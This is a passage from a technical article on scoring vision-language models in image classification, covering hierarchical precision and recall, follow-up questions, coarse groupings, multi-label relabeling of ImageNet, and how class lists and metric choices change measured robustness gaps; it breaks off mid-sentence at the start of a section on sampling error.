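Even a matching rule that never misread an answer would need a policy on answers that are true but differ from the label. Strict scoring marks all of these wrong:

- "Dog" for a Norfolk terrier is true but more general than the label.
- "Brooklyn Bridge" for a photograph labeled "suspension bridge" is more specific than the label, and true if the model has the right bridge.
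- "T-shirt" for a photograph labeled "sunglasses" may name another object in the picture. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph in which their annotators found a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, which are all ImageNet classes.

A class hierarchy helps score answers that are too general or too specific. Scoring an answer like "T-shirt", which names another object in the image, requires adding labels to the image instead.

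### Scoring answers on a tree

WordNet links each noun to broader ones. A much simplified piece of it, with one famous bridge added by hand, looks like this:

- object → animal → dog → terrier → Norfolk terrier
- object → animal → dog → terrier → Norwich terrier
- object → animal → cat → Persian cat
- object → ball → tennis ball
- object → bridge → suspension bridge → Brooklyn Bridge

The simplest remedy is to accept any ancestor of the label except the root, so that "dog" and "animal" both count for a Norfolk terrier. This also rewards vagueness, since a model that answers "animal" to every picture of an animal gets full marks. When Conti and colleagues added "Be generic" to their question, the share of correct but general answers rose by 9.1 points on average, while the share of correct and specific answers fell sharply. A score that accepts every ancestor would not show that fall. The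 evaluator can set the broadest answer to accept, such as "dog" for a Norfolk terrier, but then has to choose one for every part of the tree.

Another option is to give partial credit based on distance in the label hierarchy. If $d$ is the number of links between the answer and the label, the credit could be $1/(1+d)$. For an image labeled "Norfolk terrier", the answer "dog" is two links away and gets a third of a point. But "Norwich terrier" is also two links away, up to "terrier" and down again, so this wrong answer earns as much credit as "dog", which is correct but less specific.

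Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by using two numbers. Let $\text{anc}(v)$ be the set of nodes on the path from the root to $v$, including both ends. For an answer $a$ and a label $y$,

$$\text{hP} = \frac{|\text{anc}(a) \cap \text{anc}(y)|}{|\text{anc}(a)|}, \qquad \text{hR} = \frac{|\text{anc}(a) \cap \text{anc}(y)|}{|\text{anc}(y)|}.$$

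Hierarchical precision (hP) falls when the answer contains something false, and hierarchical recall (hR) falls when it leaves something out. Both are averaged over all images and can be combined into an F1 score, their harmonic mean.

The table scores six answers to a photograph of a Norfolk terrier holding a tennis ball.

| Answer | True? | Ancestors accepted | Distance credit | hP | hR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
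| Norfolk terrier | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog | yes | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Animal | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Norwich terrier | no | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Persian cat | no | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Tennis ball | yes | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

An answer with a precision of 1 and a lower recall is correct but less specific than the label. The F1 score loses this information and ranks the wrong breed above "dog", so it is better to report precision and recall separately.

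"Tennis ball" scores lowest of the six answers under the tree, although the ball is in the picture. Scoring with the tree also penalizes correct detail. For the label "suspension bridge", the answer "Brooklyn Bridge" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.75, because its path has one more node than the label's. If the tree had no node for that bridge, the evaluator would probably map the answer to "suspension bridge" and give it full marks. An evaluator who wants to accept more specific answers should therefore count any descendant of the label as a match.

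Partial credit can make serious mistakes look mild. In one of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' examples, "neckwear" for a pith helmet has a precision of 0.75. The score also depends on how finely the label tree is divided. WordNet puts "hunting dog" between "dog" and "terrier", and adding that node to the example lowers the recall of "dog" from 0.60 to 0.50 for the same answer and image. In a robustness test, partial credit also shrinks the shift gap. If a model names the right terrier in a photograph and the wrong one in a sketch, strict accuracy drops from 1 to 0, but F1 drops only to 0.80.

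The evaluator still has to place each answer on the tree, which is the same matching problem with more candidates, since "dog" and "terrier" are now possible matches. Text similarity is a poor substitute for the tree because a high score is poor evidence that an answer lies on the right branch, especially for species. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared similarity in Sentence-BERT's embedding space with hierarchical precision on 100,000 pairs of names from each of two taxonomies, one of species and one of general concepts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank all the pairs identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.02 for species and 0.34 for general concepts.

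### Asking for more detail

Instead of deciding what "dog" is worth, an evaluator can ask the model which kind of dog it sees. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, built such a test from ImageNet. It works as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to its largest labeled object and ask "What's this?" Without the crop, a model might describe the tree instead of the porcupine.
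2. Grade the answer by the nearest-name rule, with EVA-CLIP, a contrastive model, as the encoder.
3. If the answer is wrong, use the same encoder to find the ancestor of the true class that is closest to it.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, use that ancestor in a follow-up question. "A black dog standing in the water" leads to "What type of dog is this?", and the model can now say "Newfoundland".
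5. If the similarity is below the threshold, ask only "What type of object is this?"

The threshold is meant to stop the question from revealing something the model hasn't noticed, but it can fail. If a model calls a husky a wolf, its answer may be similar enough to "dog" to trigger "What type of dog is this?", which reveals that the animal is a dog.

The follow-up also gives the model a second attempt, but only when its first answer didn't match. If the evaluator keeps the answers that were already correct, the score can't fall. A contrastive classifier normally gets one attempt, so it is fairest to report the model's accuracy both before and after the follow-up. Accuracy before the follow-up measures how often the model gives the right level of detail unprompted, and accuracy afterward is closer to a measure of what the model can recognize.

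The similarity threshold could introduce a bias on shifted images. "A pencil drawing of a dog" may be less similar to "dog" than "a black dog" is, so the model would get the vaguer follow-up question for the drawing and the more helpful one for the photograph. That would widen the accuracy gap between the two sets. This is an inference, which an evaluator could check by counting how often each set triggers each question. Cropping also requires a box around the object, so anyone using a shift set without boxes would have to draw them or leave both sets uncropped.

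*MYOPIA* (2026) tests a procedure in which the model works down a tree of questions, starting at the root. Each question has a fixed set of answers, and the model's answer determines the next question until the model reaches a class. The questions don't depend on the true label, so they reveal nothing about it. But the model can't go back, so one early mistake rules out the right class. If a model were right 95% of the time at each of five levels, and its mistakes were independent, it would reach the right class 77% of the time.

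An evaluator can also ask about each level of a taxonomy separately. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) turns four image datasets into about a million four-choice questions, each with all four options from the same level. The results show the level at which a model starts to fail, for instance when it recognizes a dog but can't identify it as a terrier. They can also be used to check hierarchical consistency, meaning whether a model is right at every level for the same image. Accuracy at each level doesn't measure this, because a model that is 90% accurate at each of four levels could be right on all four for anywhere from 60% to 90% of images, depending on whether its errors fall on the same images.

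### LAION-C and its 16 groups

Merging classes into coarse groups avoids the problem of how specific an answer must be. If the only options are broad categories such as "dog", "cat" and "boat", no one has to decide how much credit to give the answer "dog" when the original label is a specific breed.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 coarse groups so that people can take the same test as models. The team kept 273 validation images per group and removed by hand any image that showed objects from two groups. They then applied six distortions at five intensities, producing 131,040 images. The distortions were meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on billions of web images, which already include the blur and noise of ImageNet-C.

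The instructions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro describe the model as "an image-recognition API" and list the 16 categories with examples, such as German shepherd and labrador for "dog". They warn that the distortion may be severe and require a one-word best guess. This is effectively the full-list format, but the list is short enough to cause few problems. To limit the number of requests, the team used 100 images per category, which produced 48,000 images after distortion.

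The 19 human participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities.

| Distortion | EVA-G | ViT-H | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
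| Glitched | 70.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o comes close to the best person and beats the average person, though the models had no time limit. Five of the 16 vision models in the paper's main comparison score higher than GPT-4o. All 16 had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the table doesn't show how well an ordinary CLIP model would do when choosing among 16 names.

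The vision models needed a separate conversion because they return probabilities for 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each group and took the group with the highest average, so that groups with many classes would have no advantage. But averaging can put large groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the dog group contains 100 breeds and the ball group contains five classes. A classifier that gives dogs a 90% probability but can't distinguish the breed may spread that 90% evenly, for an average of 0.9% per breed. If the remaining 10% goes to the balls, their average is 2%, and the prediction is "ball". Adding up the probabilities would give "dog". Distortions that blur the breed but leave the dog recognizable could therefore lower a vision model's score for losing detail that the test doesn't measure, while a language model that answers "dog" would avoid this penalty.

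Coarse groups don't fully solve the problem of other objects in the image either, because some distortions add objects. The mosaic distortion builds the picture out of small photographs, and the sticker distortion adds patches cut from other images. GPT-4o called one mosaic of a fruit a butterfly, explaining that many of the small images showed butterflies. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's mistakes on the sticker images typically come from the stickers. Some of these answers may correctly describe something in the image and be wrong only because the model was asked for the "main object".

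Merging classes also hides many errors on undistorted images. ViT-H classifies 88.6% of undistorted ImageNet photographs correctly with 1,000 classes and 99.8% with the 16 groups. Its LAION-C score also uses the 16 groups, so the drop in accuracy should be measured from 99.8%, which gives 42.5 points, rather than from 88.6%, which gives 31.3. The paper gives no undistorted score for GPT-4o or Gemini, so their drops on LAION-C are unknown.

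### Accepting every valid label

For pictures with several objects, the direct remedy is to list every correct label. Kisel and colleagues did this for the 31,250 ordinary ImageNet photographs in their 625 classes. They found one valid label for 57.8% of the images, several for 37.9% and none for 4.3%. For 9.5% of the images, the annotators found valid labels but rejected ImageNet's original one.

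An answer counts as correct if it matches any valid label. It also counts if it matches a class that the team treats as equivalent to a valid one, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", "bookstore" and "library", or "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky". The team applied these equivalences to the original labels as well, so they don't explain the differences below. If $L_i$ is the set of valid labels for image $i$ and $L_i^*$ is that set with the equivalent classes added, a prediction $p_i$ scores

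$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \in L_i^* \text{ or } L_i \text{ is empty,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The next table shows how this affects accuracy. For the multimodal language models, it uses the higher of the open-ended and remapped full-list scores. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows roughly how often the model gave an image's original label when that label had been rejected.

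| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Repeats rejected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 | 14% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38% |
| SigLIP 2 (smaller) | 83.3% | 86.8% | +3.5 | 46% |
| SigLIP 2 (larger) | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 48% |
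| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 58% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 | 61% |

The multimodal language models gain the most, the contrastive SigLIP 2 models gain about 3 points, and the supervised classifiers hardly change. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7.

EVA-02's score stays about the same because it loses credit on 5.8% of the images and gains it on 5.7%. It often repeats a rejected label, most likely because it learned ImageNet's labeling habits, including the mistaken ones, from the training images. General ability matters too, since PaliGemma 2 rarely repeats a rejected label partly because it rarely gives the original label at all. But GPT-4o is also more accurate than EVA-02 on images whose original label was rejected, naming a valid label on about 38% of them compared with 28%.

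Accepting more labels also makes a test easier. PaliGemma 2 scores 54.6% on images with several valid labels and 39.7% on images with one. When any valid label counts, a model gets the same credit for naming something in the background as for naming the main object, which matters if the evaluator wants to measure how well the model identifies the main subject of a picture.

Giving every model credit on the images with no valid label favors weak models. Excluding those images lowers PaliGemma 2's score on the new labels by 2.3 points, to 45.6%, but lowers GPT-4o's by only 0.8 and EVA-02's by 0.4. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 grows slightly, from 7.7 to 8.0 points, so the main result still holds. The credit could account for up to 4.3 points of any model's gain, which would be a large part of PaliGemma 2's.

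A more serious worry is that the annotation tool showed annotators the top 20 model predictions for each image so that they didn't have to remember 1,000 classes. This made it easier to spot a forgotten object, but it may also have nudged them toward labels that models tend to give.

A second round of annotation suggests that the new labels are unreliable on the hardest images. Annotators went back to the 2,972 images whose original label they had rejected. They saw the original label, the new label, and predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without being told the source of each. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer, alone or alongside others. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55%. Some of that rise reflects real errors in the first round, but some may come from showing annotators GPT-4o's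 answers while they chose the correct labels.

The new labels don't cover the shift sets, which mostly have one label per image. Using the new labels for ordinary photographs and single labels for sketches would widen GPT-4o's gap by 6 points and narrow EVA-02's by 0.1, so the choice of labels alone would make GPT-4o look less robust.

### Four kinds of weasel

To see whether leaving out most wild animals affected their conclusions, Kisel and colleagues tested the models on 159 images from four classes (weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret) that an expert had relabeled for earlier work. The expert agreed with ImageNet's original label on only 70.4% of these images.

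| Model, with the full list | Original labels | Expert labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 25.8% | 28.9% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.3% | 50.9% | +10.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 44.7% | 61.0% | +16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% | +20.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (larger) | 67.9% | 91.8% | +23.9 |
| EVA-02 | 73.6% | 80.5% | +6.9 |

The supervised classifier again improves less than GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, but the multimodal language models no longer improve the most as a group. SigLIP 2 improves more than any of them, and LLaVA-OneVision improves less than EVA-02, probably because LLaVA-OneVision can't tell these animals apart under either set of labels. GPT-4o overtakes EVA-02, although with 159 images a lead of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

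These classes also pose a granularity problem. In American English, "weasel" can mean the whole family, including minks, polecats and ferrets, but ImageNet uses it for one class alongside separate classes for the other three. A model that answers "weasel" for a mink may be giving a correct general answer, but a scorer will record a confusion between two species. A label tree helps only if it has separate nodes for the two meanings and the evaluator can tell which one the answer refers to.

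### How lost detail widens a shift gap

A drawing of a dog may leave out the coat and coloring that identify the breed. If the correct label is a breed, the answers "dog" and "candle" are equally wrong under strict accuracy, even though "dog" omits only a detail that the drawing may not show and "candle" misidentifies the object.

An evaluator can separate them by scoring the same answers twice. Let $c$ be the share of images for which the answer falls in the right coarse group, and $d$ the share of those for which it also gives the exact class. Strict accuracy is $c \cdot d$, and the gap splits into two parts:

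$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{shift}})\, d_{\text{original}}}_{\text{objects not recognized}} + \underbrace{c_{\text{shift}}\,(d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{shift}})}_{\text{detail lost}}.$$

Suppose a model puts 98% of photographs and 90% of sketches in the right group. Among the images it groups correctly, it identifies the exact class for 85% of photographs and 55% of sketches. Its exact-class accuracy is then 83.3% on photographs and 49.5% on sketches, a gap of 33.8 points. Only 6.8 of those points come from putting more sketches in the wrong group, and the other 27 come from more often choosing the wrong class within the right group.

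In the full-list format, this analysis needs no new requests to the model, because the evaluator can assign each predicted class to a group afterwards. If the image shows a Norfolk terrier, a prediction of "Norwich terrier" counts toward $c$ but not $d$, as does the answer "dog" in the open-ended format.

When an image loses detail, a multimodal language model's score can fall more than that of a classifier that recognizes just as much. A classifier that can't tell which of two terrier breeds an image shows must still pick one, and will be right about half the time. A language model can answer "terrier", which is correct but earns no credit under strict scoring. If sketches lead to more of these broad answers, the language model's robustness gap widens for a reason unrelated to recognition. Requiring an exact class or asking a follow-up question would make the comparison fairer.

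The effect is probably largest on ImageNet-Sketch, which includes all of ImageNet's dog breeds, and smaller on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, whose creators chose classes that are easier to tell apart. The experiments above don't measure it, because Kisel and colleagues and Conti and colleagues didn't use these datasets, and Li and colleagues scored LAION-C only by group. Li and colleagues did run vision models on ImageNet-C with both 1,000 classes and 16 groups, but used the results to show that LAION-C is harder. Every LAION-C image can be traced to its original ImageNet class, so rescoring the vision models on those classes would show how much of their accuracy loss comes from having to make finer distinctions. Researchers would have to rerun GPT-4o and Gemini with the longer list of classes, because an answer of "dog" doesn't show whether the model could have named the breed.

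## Calculating the accuracy gap between original and shifted images

The shift gap is the difference between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the shifted images, so it also reflects any other difference between the two tests. To isolate the effect of the images, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same, including the classes, question format, distractor pool, matching rule, prompt, labels and batching. Several published results tables compare accuracies measured on different sets of classes.

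### When renditions look easier than photographs

Ramachandran and colleagues tested seven multimodal language models in the full-list format on ImageNet and five shifted sets. For comparison, they included OpenCLIP H, a contrastive classifier, and Model Soups ViT-G, a supervised classifier made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and three of the shifted sets, with the shift gap in parentheses. A negative gap means the model scored higher on the shifted set.

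| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9 | 84.2 (6.7) | 74.2 (16.7) | 95.5 (−4.5) |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 78.3 (6.0) | 73.2 (11.1) | 93.8 (−9.4) |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 71.6 (5.6) | 67.3 (9.9) | 84.4 (−7.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 75.8 (−1.0) | 69.4 (5.4) | 82.1 (−7.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 69.8 (4.1) | 57.2 (16.7) | 71.4 (2.5) |
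| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 54.5 (8.4) | 57.4 (5.4) | 70.4 (−7.5) |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 47.0 (8.9) | 45.2 (10.7) | 56.1 (−0.2) |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 | 49.4 (6.2) | 51.2 (4.4) | 66.3 (−10.8) |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 (0.9) | 47.1 (2.0) | 65.1 (−15.9) |

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so their gaps are fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o loses 5.6 points on new photographs and 9.9 on sketches. The ImageNet-R column is stranger because eight of the nine models appear to recognize paintings, toys and tattoos better than ordinary photographs.

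The likely reason is that ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which its makers chose to be easy to tell apart. Other contrastive classifiers show the same pattern. The post *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports that a larger OpenCLIP model, G/14, scores 80.1% on ImageNet and 92.1% on ImageNet-R. The InternVL documentation reports that its contrastive model, InternVL-C, scores 83.2% on ImageNet and 83.8% on ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes, even though the ImageNet-A photographs are deliberately difficult. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes, G/14 loses 11.2 points and InternVL-C loses 9.3, so drawings aren't inherently easier.

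It helps to write out what the subtraction contains. Let $\text{acc}(S, C)$ be the accuracy on images $S$ with candidate set $C$. Let $O$ be the ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes, $O'$ the ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, and $R$ the renditions. If the model chooses among 1,000 names for the photographs and 200 for the renditions, then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{acc}(O, C_{1000}) - \text{acc}(R, C_{200}) ={}& \big[\text{acc}(O', C_{200}) - \text{acc}(R, C_{200})\big] \\ &- \big[\text{acc}(O', C_{200}) - \text{acc}(O', C_{1000})\big] \\ &- \big[\text{acc}(O', C_{1000}) - \text{acc}(O, C_{1000})\big].\end{aligned}$$

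The first bracket is the accuracy gap that researchers want to measure. The second is the benefit of a shorter list of labels, and the third is how much easier the 200 classes are than the average ImageNet class. When the last two add up to more than the first, the model seems to do better on the shifted images than on the originals.

For a contrastive classifier, the evaluator can calculate accuracy on the original images over the 200 classes by ignoring the scores for the other 800. For a multimodal language model, the evaluator has to rerun the model on the 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs of those 200 classes, with a prompt that lists only their names.

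Ramachandran and colleagues write that the prompt lists all possible classes. They don't say, in the paper or its appendix, whether the ImageNet-R prompt listed 200 or 1,000 names, or how many images each score in the main table is based on. If the language models were given 1,000 names while OpenCLIP H had only 200, comparing GPT-4o's 84.4% with OpenCLIP H's 93.8% would also be unfair.

The published scores limit how large the true gap can be, because accuracy on the matching photographs can't exceed 100%. OpenCLIP H lost at most 6.2 points on ImageNet-R, and GPT-4o lost at most 15.6. Llama 3.2 seems to gain the most, but it could have lost as many as 35 points.

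A difference between two language models on ImageNet-R is easier to trust than either model's accuracy gap, provided both models chose from the same list of labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash score within a point of each other on ImageNet, but 2.0 Flash leads by 10.6 points on ImageNet-R and 12.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. The length of the list can't explain these leads, so they are good evidence that 1.5 Pro handles renditions less well.

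Ramachandran and colleagues' project page lists the paper under ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but the newest models in the paper date from April 2025. The scores are therefore more useful as a worked example than as a guide to what current models can do.

### Why would a model do better on ImageNet-V2?

Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 1.0 point higher on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, and a shorter class list can't explain the gain. If the evaluation used all 50,000 ImageNet images and all 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images, the sampling error on the gap is about ±0.9 points. That could turn a small loss into a small gain, but it is too small to reverse a typical loss of about 6 points.

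The model isn't unusually robust in general, either. Ramachandran and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take scene depth into account. It lost 19.1 points on ImageNet-C and 17.9 on ImageNet-3DCC, while GPT-4o lost 14.7 and 16.1.

The order of the images might be involved, since Kisel and colleagues found that same-class batches inflate scores. With batches of 100 in folder order, each ImageNet-V2 request would contain ten images from each of ten classes. But each ImageNet request would contain only two classes, which should inflate the original score at least as much. Image order would explain the result only if the team shuffled one set and not the other, and if Gemini 2.0 Flash benefited from the order more than GPT-4o did, and there is no direct evidence of either.

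Another possibility is that ImageNet-V2 was in the model's training data. Ramachandran and colleagues looked for contamination by running models on photographs published after the models' release, and found no sign of it. But the examples they show cover object detection, segmentation and depth estimation, so this is only weak evidence about whether a model has memorized ImageNet-V2 labels.

A rerun with shuffled images and one image per request would test the batching explanation. With 2,000 images from each set, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2.7 points, small enough to distinguish a gain of 1 point from a loss of 6. Until someone does this, the result is best treated as unexplained and shouldn't count as evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash is immune to the shift.

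### The same shift with 26 options

Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with 26 random options each, and their results show how much the format can change a gap. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points for four contrastive classifiers and four multimodal language models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 gap | ObjectNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 96.3 | 0.8 | 14.5 |
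| EVA-CLIP | 96.8 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 96.6 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| SigLIP | 97.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.3 | −2.1 | 18.2 |
| InternVL-2 | 91.9 | 0.7 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 94.0 | −1.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 97.4 | 0.6 | 10.5 |

OpenAI's CLIP loses 0.8 points on ImageNet-V2, and LLaVA-1.5 gains 2.1. With the full list, OpenCLIP H loses 6.0. That comparison is between different models, which could explain part of the difference.

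OpenCLIP ViT-bigG allows a better comparison, because it appears to be the G/14 model from *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*.

| OpenCLIP G/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 80.1% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| 26 random options | 96.6% | 96.6% | 83.2% |

The model's accuracy gap on ImageNet-V2 falls from 6.5 points to zero with random options, which hide nearly all the extra mistakes it makes on the new photographs.

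The ObjectNet gap widens instead, from 7.1 points to 13.4, because random options raise the ImageNet score by 16.5 points but the ObjectNet score by only 10.2. The full-list test on ObjectNet may already have been easy. If it used only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the model had far fewer names to confuse than it did on ImageNet, and the 7.1 points understate the effect of the shift. The class lists also differed in the 26-option test, so the 13.4-point gap isn't quite a fair comparison either.

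Image preparation could also contribute. Most classifiers need a square input, but ObjectNet's photographs vary in shape, so the evaluator has to crop or squash them. According to the model card for Apple's *DFN5B CLIP ViT H 14 378*, another contrastive classifier, squashing lowers the model's ObjectNet accuracy to 73.7%, and Apple cropped the center of each image instead.

The 26-option results show that multiple choice can erase a 6-point gap when both image sets use the same 1,000 classes, but they don't support a general rule that it shrinks every gap. When the class lists differ, the result also depends on where the wrong options come from.

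### How the pool of distractors changes the score

If only one wrong class outscores the right one, the model still answers a multiple-choice question correctly unless that class is among the distractors. The table applies the option-count formula to the three class lists.

| Classes in the pool | 26 options, one wrong class ahead | 26 options, five ahead | 4 options, one ahead | 4 options, five ahead |
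|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 97.5% | 88.1% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 313 (ObjectNet) | 92.0% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| 200 (ImageNet-R) | 87.4% | 50.7% | 98.5% | 92.6% |

With 26 options, a model that ranks the right class second still answers correctly if the class it ranks first is not among the 25 distractors. This happens 97.5% of the time when the distractors come from 1,000 classes, but 87.4% of the time when they come from 200. Suppose a model ranks the right class first for 70% of images and second for the other 30%, for photographs and renditions alike. It would score 99.2% on photographs with distractors from 1,000 classes and 96.2% on renditions with distractors from 200, a gap of 3 points due entirely to the number of classes.

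This example assumes that the confusing class is on the shorter list, but cutting the list from 1,000 classes to 200 will often remove it. If the 200 classes were a random sample of the 1,000, the two effects would cancel exactly on average, since randomly drawing 25 wrong classes from a random 199 is the same as randomly drawing 25 from all 999. But ImageNet-R's classes aren't a random sample. The list leaves out many of the most confusable classes, so it probably makes the questions easier. ObjectNet's list could have the opposite effect if its classes resemble each other more than ImageNet's do.

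For ImageNet-R, both sets draw their distractors from one pool if the test uses only photographs of the same 200 classes and the same list of wrong names. Preparing several sets of distractors for each class in advance, and using each set equally often for photographs and renditions, is even better because photographs and cartoons of hens then come with the same wrong answers.

### Four ways to express the same loss

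Once the two tests match, the evaluator still has to decide how to summarize the two accuracies. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the original images and $s$ its accuracy on the shift set. Three common summaries need nothing else:

$$\text{absolute gap} = p - s, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{p - s}{p}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - s}{1 - p}.$$

The absolute gap is the number of extra mistakes per 100 images. The relative loss divides that number by the original accuracy, so the same gap looks worse for a weak model. The error ratio divides the error rate on the shifted images by the error rate on the originals, so the same gap looks worse for a strong model, which made few mistakes on the originals.

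Effective robustness, the fourth measure, asks whether a model does better on the shift set than other models with the same original accuracy. The evaluator plots many models, fits a trend line and measures how far a given model lies above it. A straight line through plain accuracies can give impossible predictions. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-V2 scores predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18.2% on ImageNet. Researchers therefore often fit the line on the logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that predictions stay between 0 and 1:

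$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{effective robustness} = s - \text{logit}^{-1}\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big).$$

The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ come from the other models.

The measures can give conflicting comparisons, even of two models from the same experiment. In the tests by Ramachandran and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 77.20% on ImageNet and 71.57% on ImageNet-V2, while Qwen2-VL scores 55.54% and 49.39%. The table compares the two models, with effective robustness calculated from three trend lines: one through the other five language models, one through those five except Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to image classifiers.

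| Measure | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 5.6 points | 6.2 points | GPT-4o, barely |
| Relative loss | 7.3% | 11.1% | GPT-4o |
| Error ratio | 1.25 | 1.14 | Qwen2-VL |
| Effective robustness, five other models | −3.5 points | −0.9 points | Qwen2-VL |
| Effective robustness, without Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.3 points | −0.8 points | GPT-4o |
| Effective robustness, classifiers' line | +6.1 points | +7.9 points | Qwen2-VL |

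The absolute gaps are nearly equal. Dividing each gap by the original accuracy favors GPT-4o because it started with higher accuracy, while comparing errors favors Qwen2-VL because it already made so many on the original images. Both comparisons are valid but measure different things, and readers can calculate either from the original and shifted accuracies.

Effective robustness is the most informative of the four measures when there are enough models to fit the line reliably, but five is too few. The line has a slope of 1.09 and an intercept of −0.23 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.91 and −0.19 without it. Removing that one unexplained result moves GPT-4o from 3.5 points below the line to slightly above it and reverses the order of the two models.

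The last row shows why the trend line should come from models tested in the same format. Against the classifiers' line, both models look 6 to 8 points more robust than expected. Some of that may be real, since these models have probably seen a wider range of pictures in training than classifiers trained only on ImageNet. But unlike the classifiers, they also had to answer in words, read a list of names and handle 100 images per request, and any of those differences could move a model off the line.

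Multiple-choice scores make the problem worse. From LLaVA-1.5's 26-option score on ImageNet, the classifiers' line predicts 64.5% on ImageNet-V2. The model actually scores 78.4%, which would give it an effective robustness of 13.9 points. LLaVA-1.5 is the weakest on ImageNet of the ten language models that Liu and colleagues tested, and most of the 13.9 points probably come from the multiple-choice format.

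The error ratio also needs care with multiple choice because, when the original error is low, a few mislabeled photographs or badly chosen distractors can change the ratio a lot. On ObjectNet, Qwen2-VL's error rate rises from only 2.6% to 13.1%, a ratio of 5.0, while LLaVA-1.5's rises from 23.7% to 41.9%, a ratio of 1.8. Qwen2-VL is clearly more robust by absolute gap but clearly less robust by error ratio.

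Reporting the absolute gap alongside both accuracies is safest for most purposes. None of these measures shows what kind of mistakes the model made, so a gap on sketches can include both objects the model didn't recognize and breeds it confused because the sketches lacked the details that distinguish them.

### Sampling error

Every accuracy comes from a limited sample of images, and a different sample would have given a slightly different result. If the images are independent, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images is about

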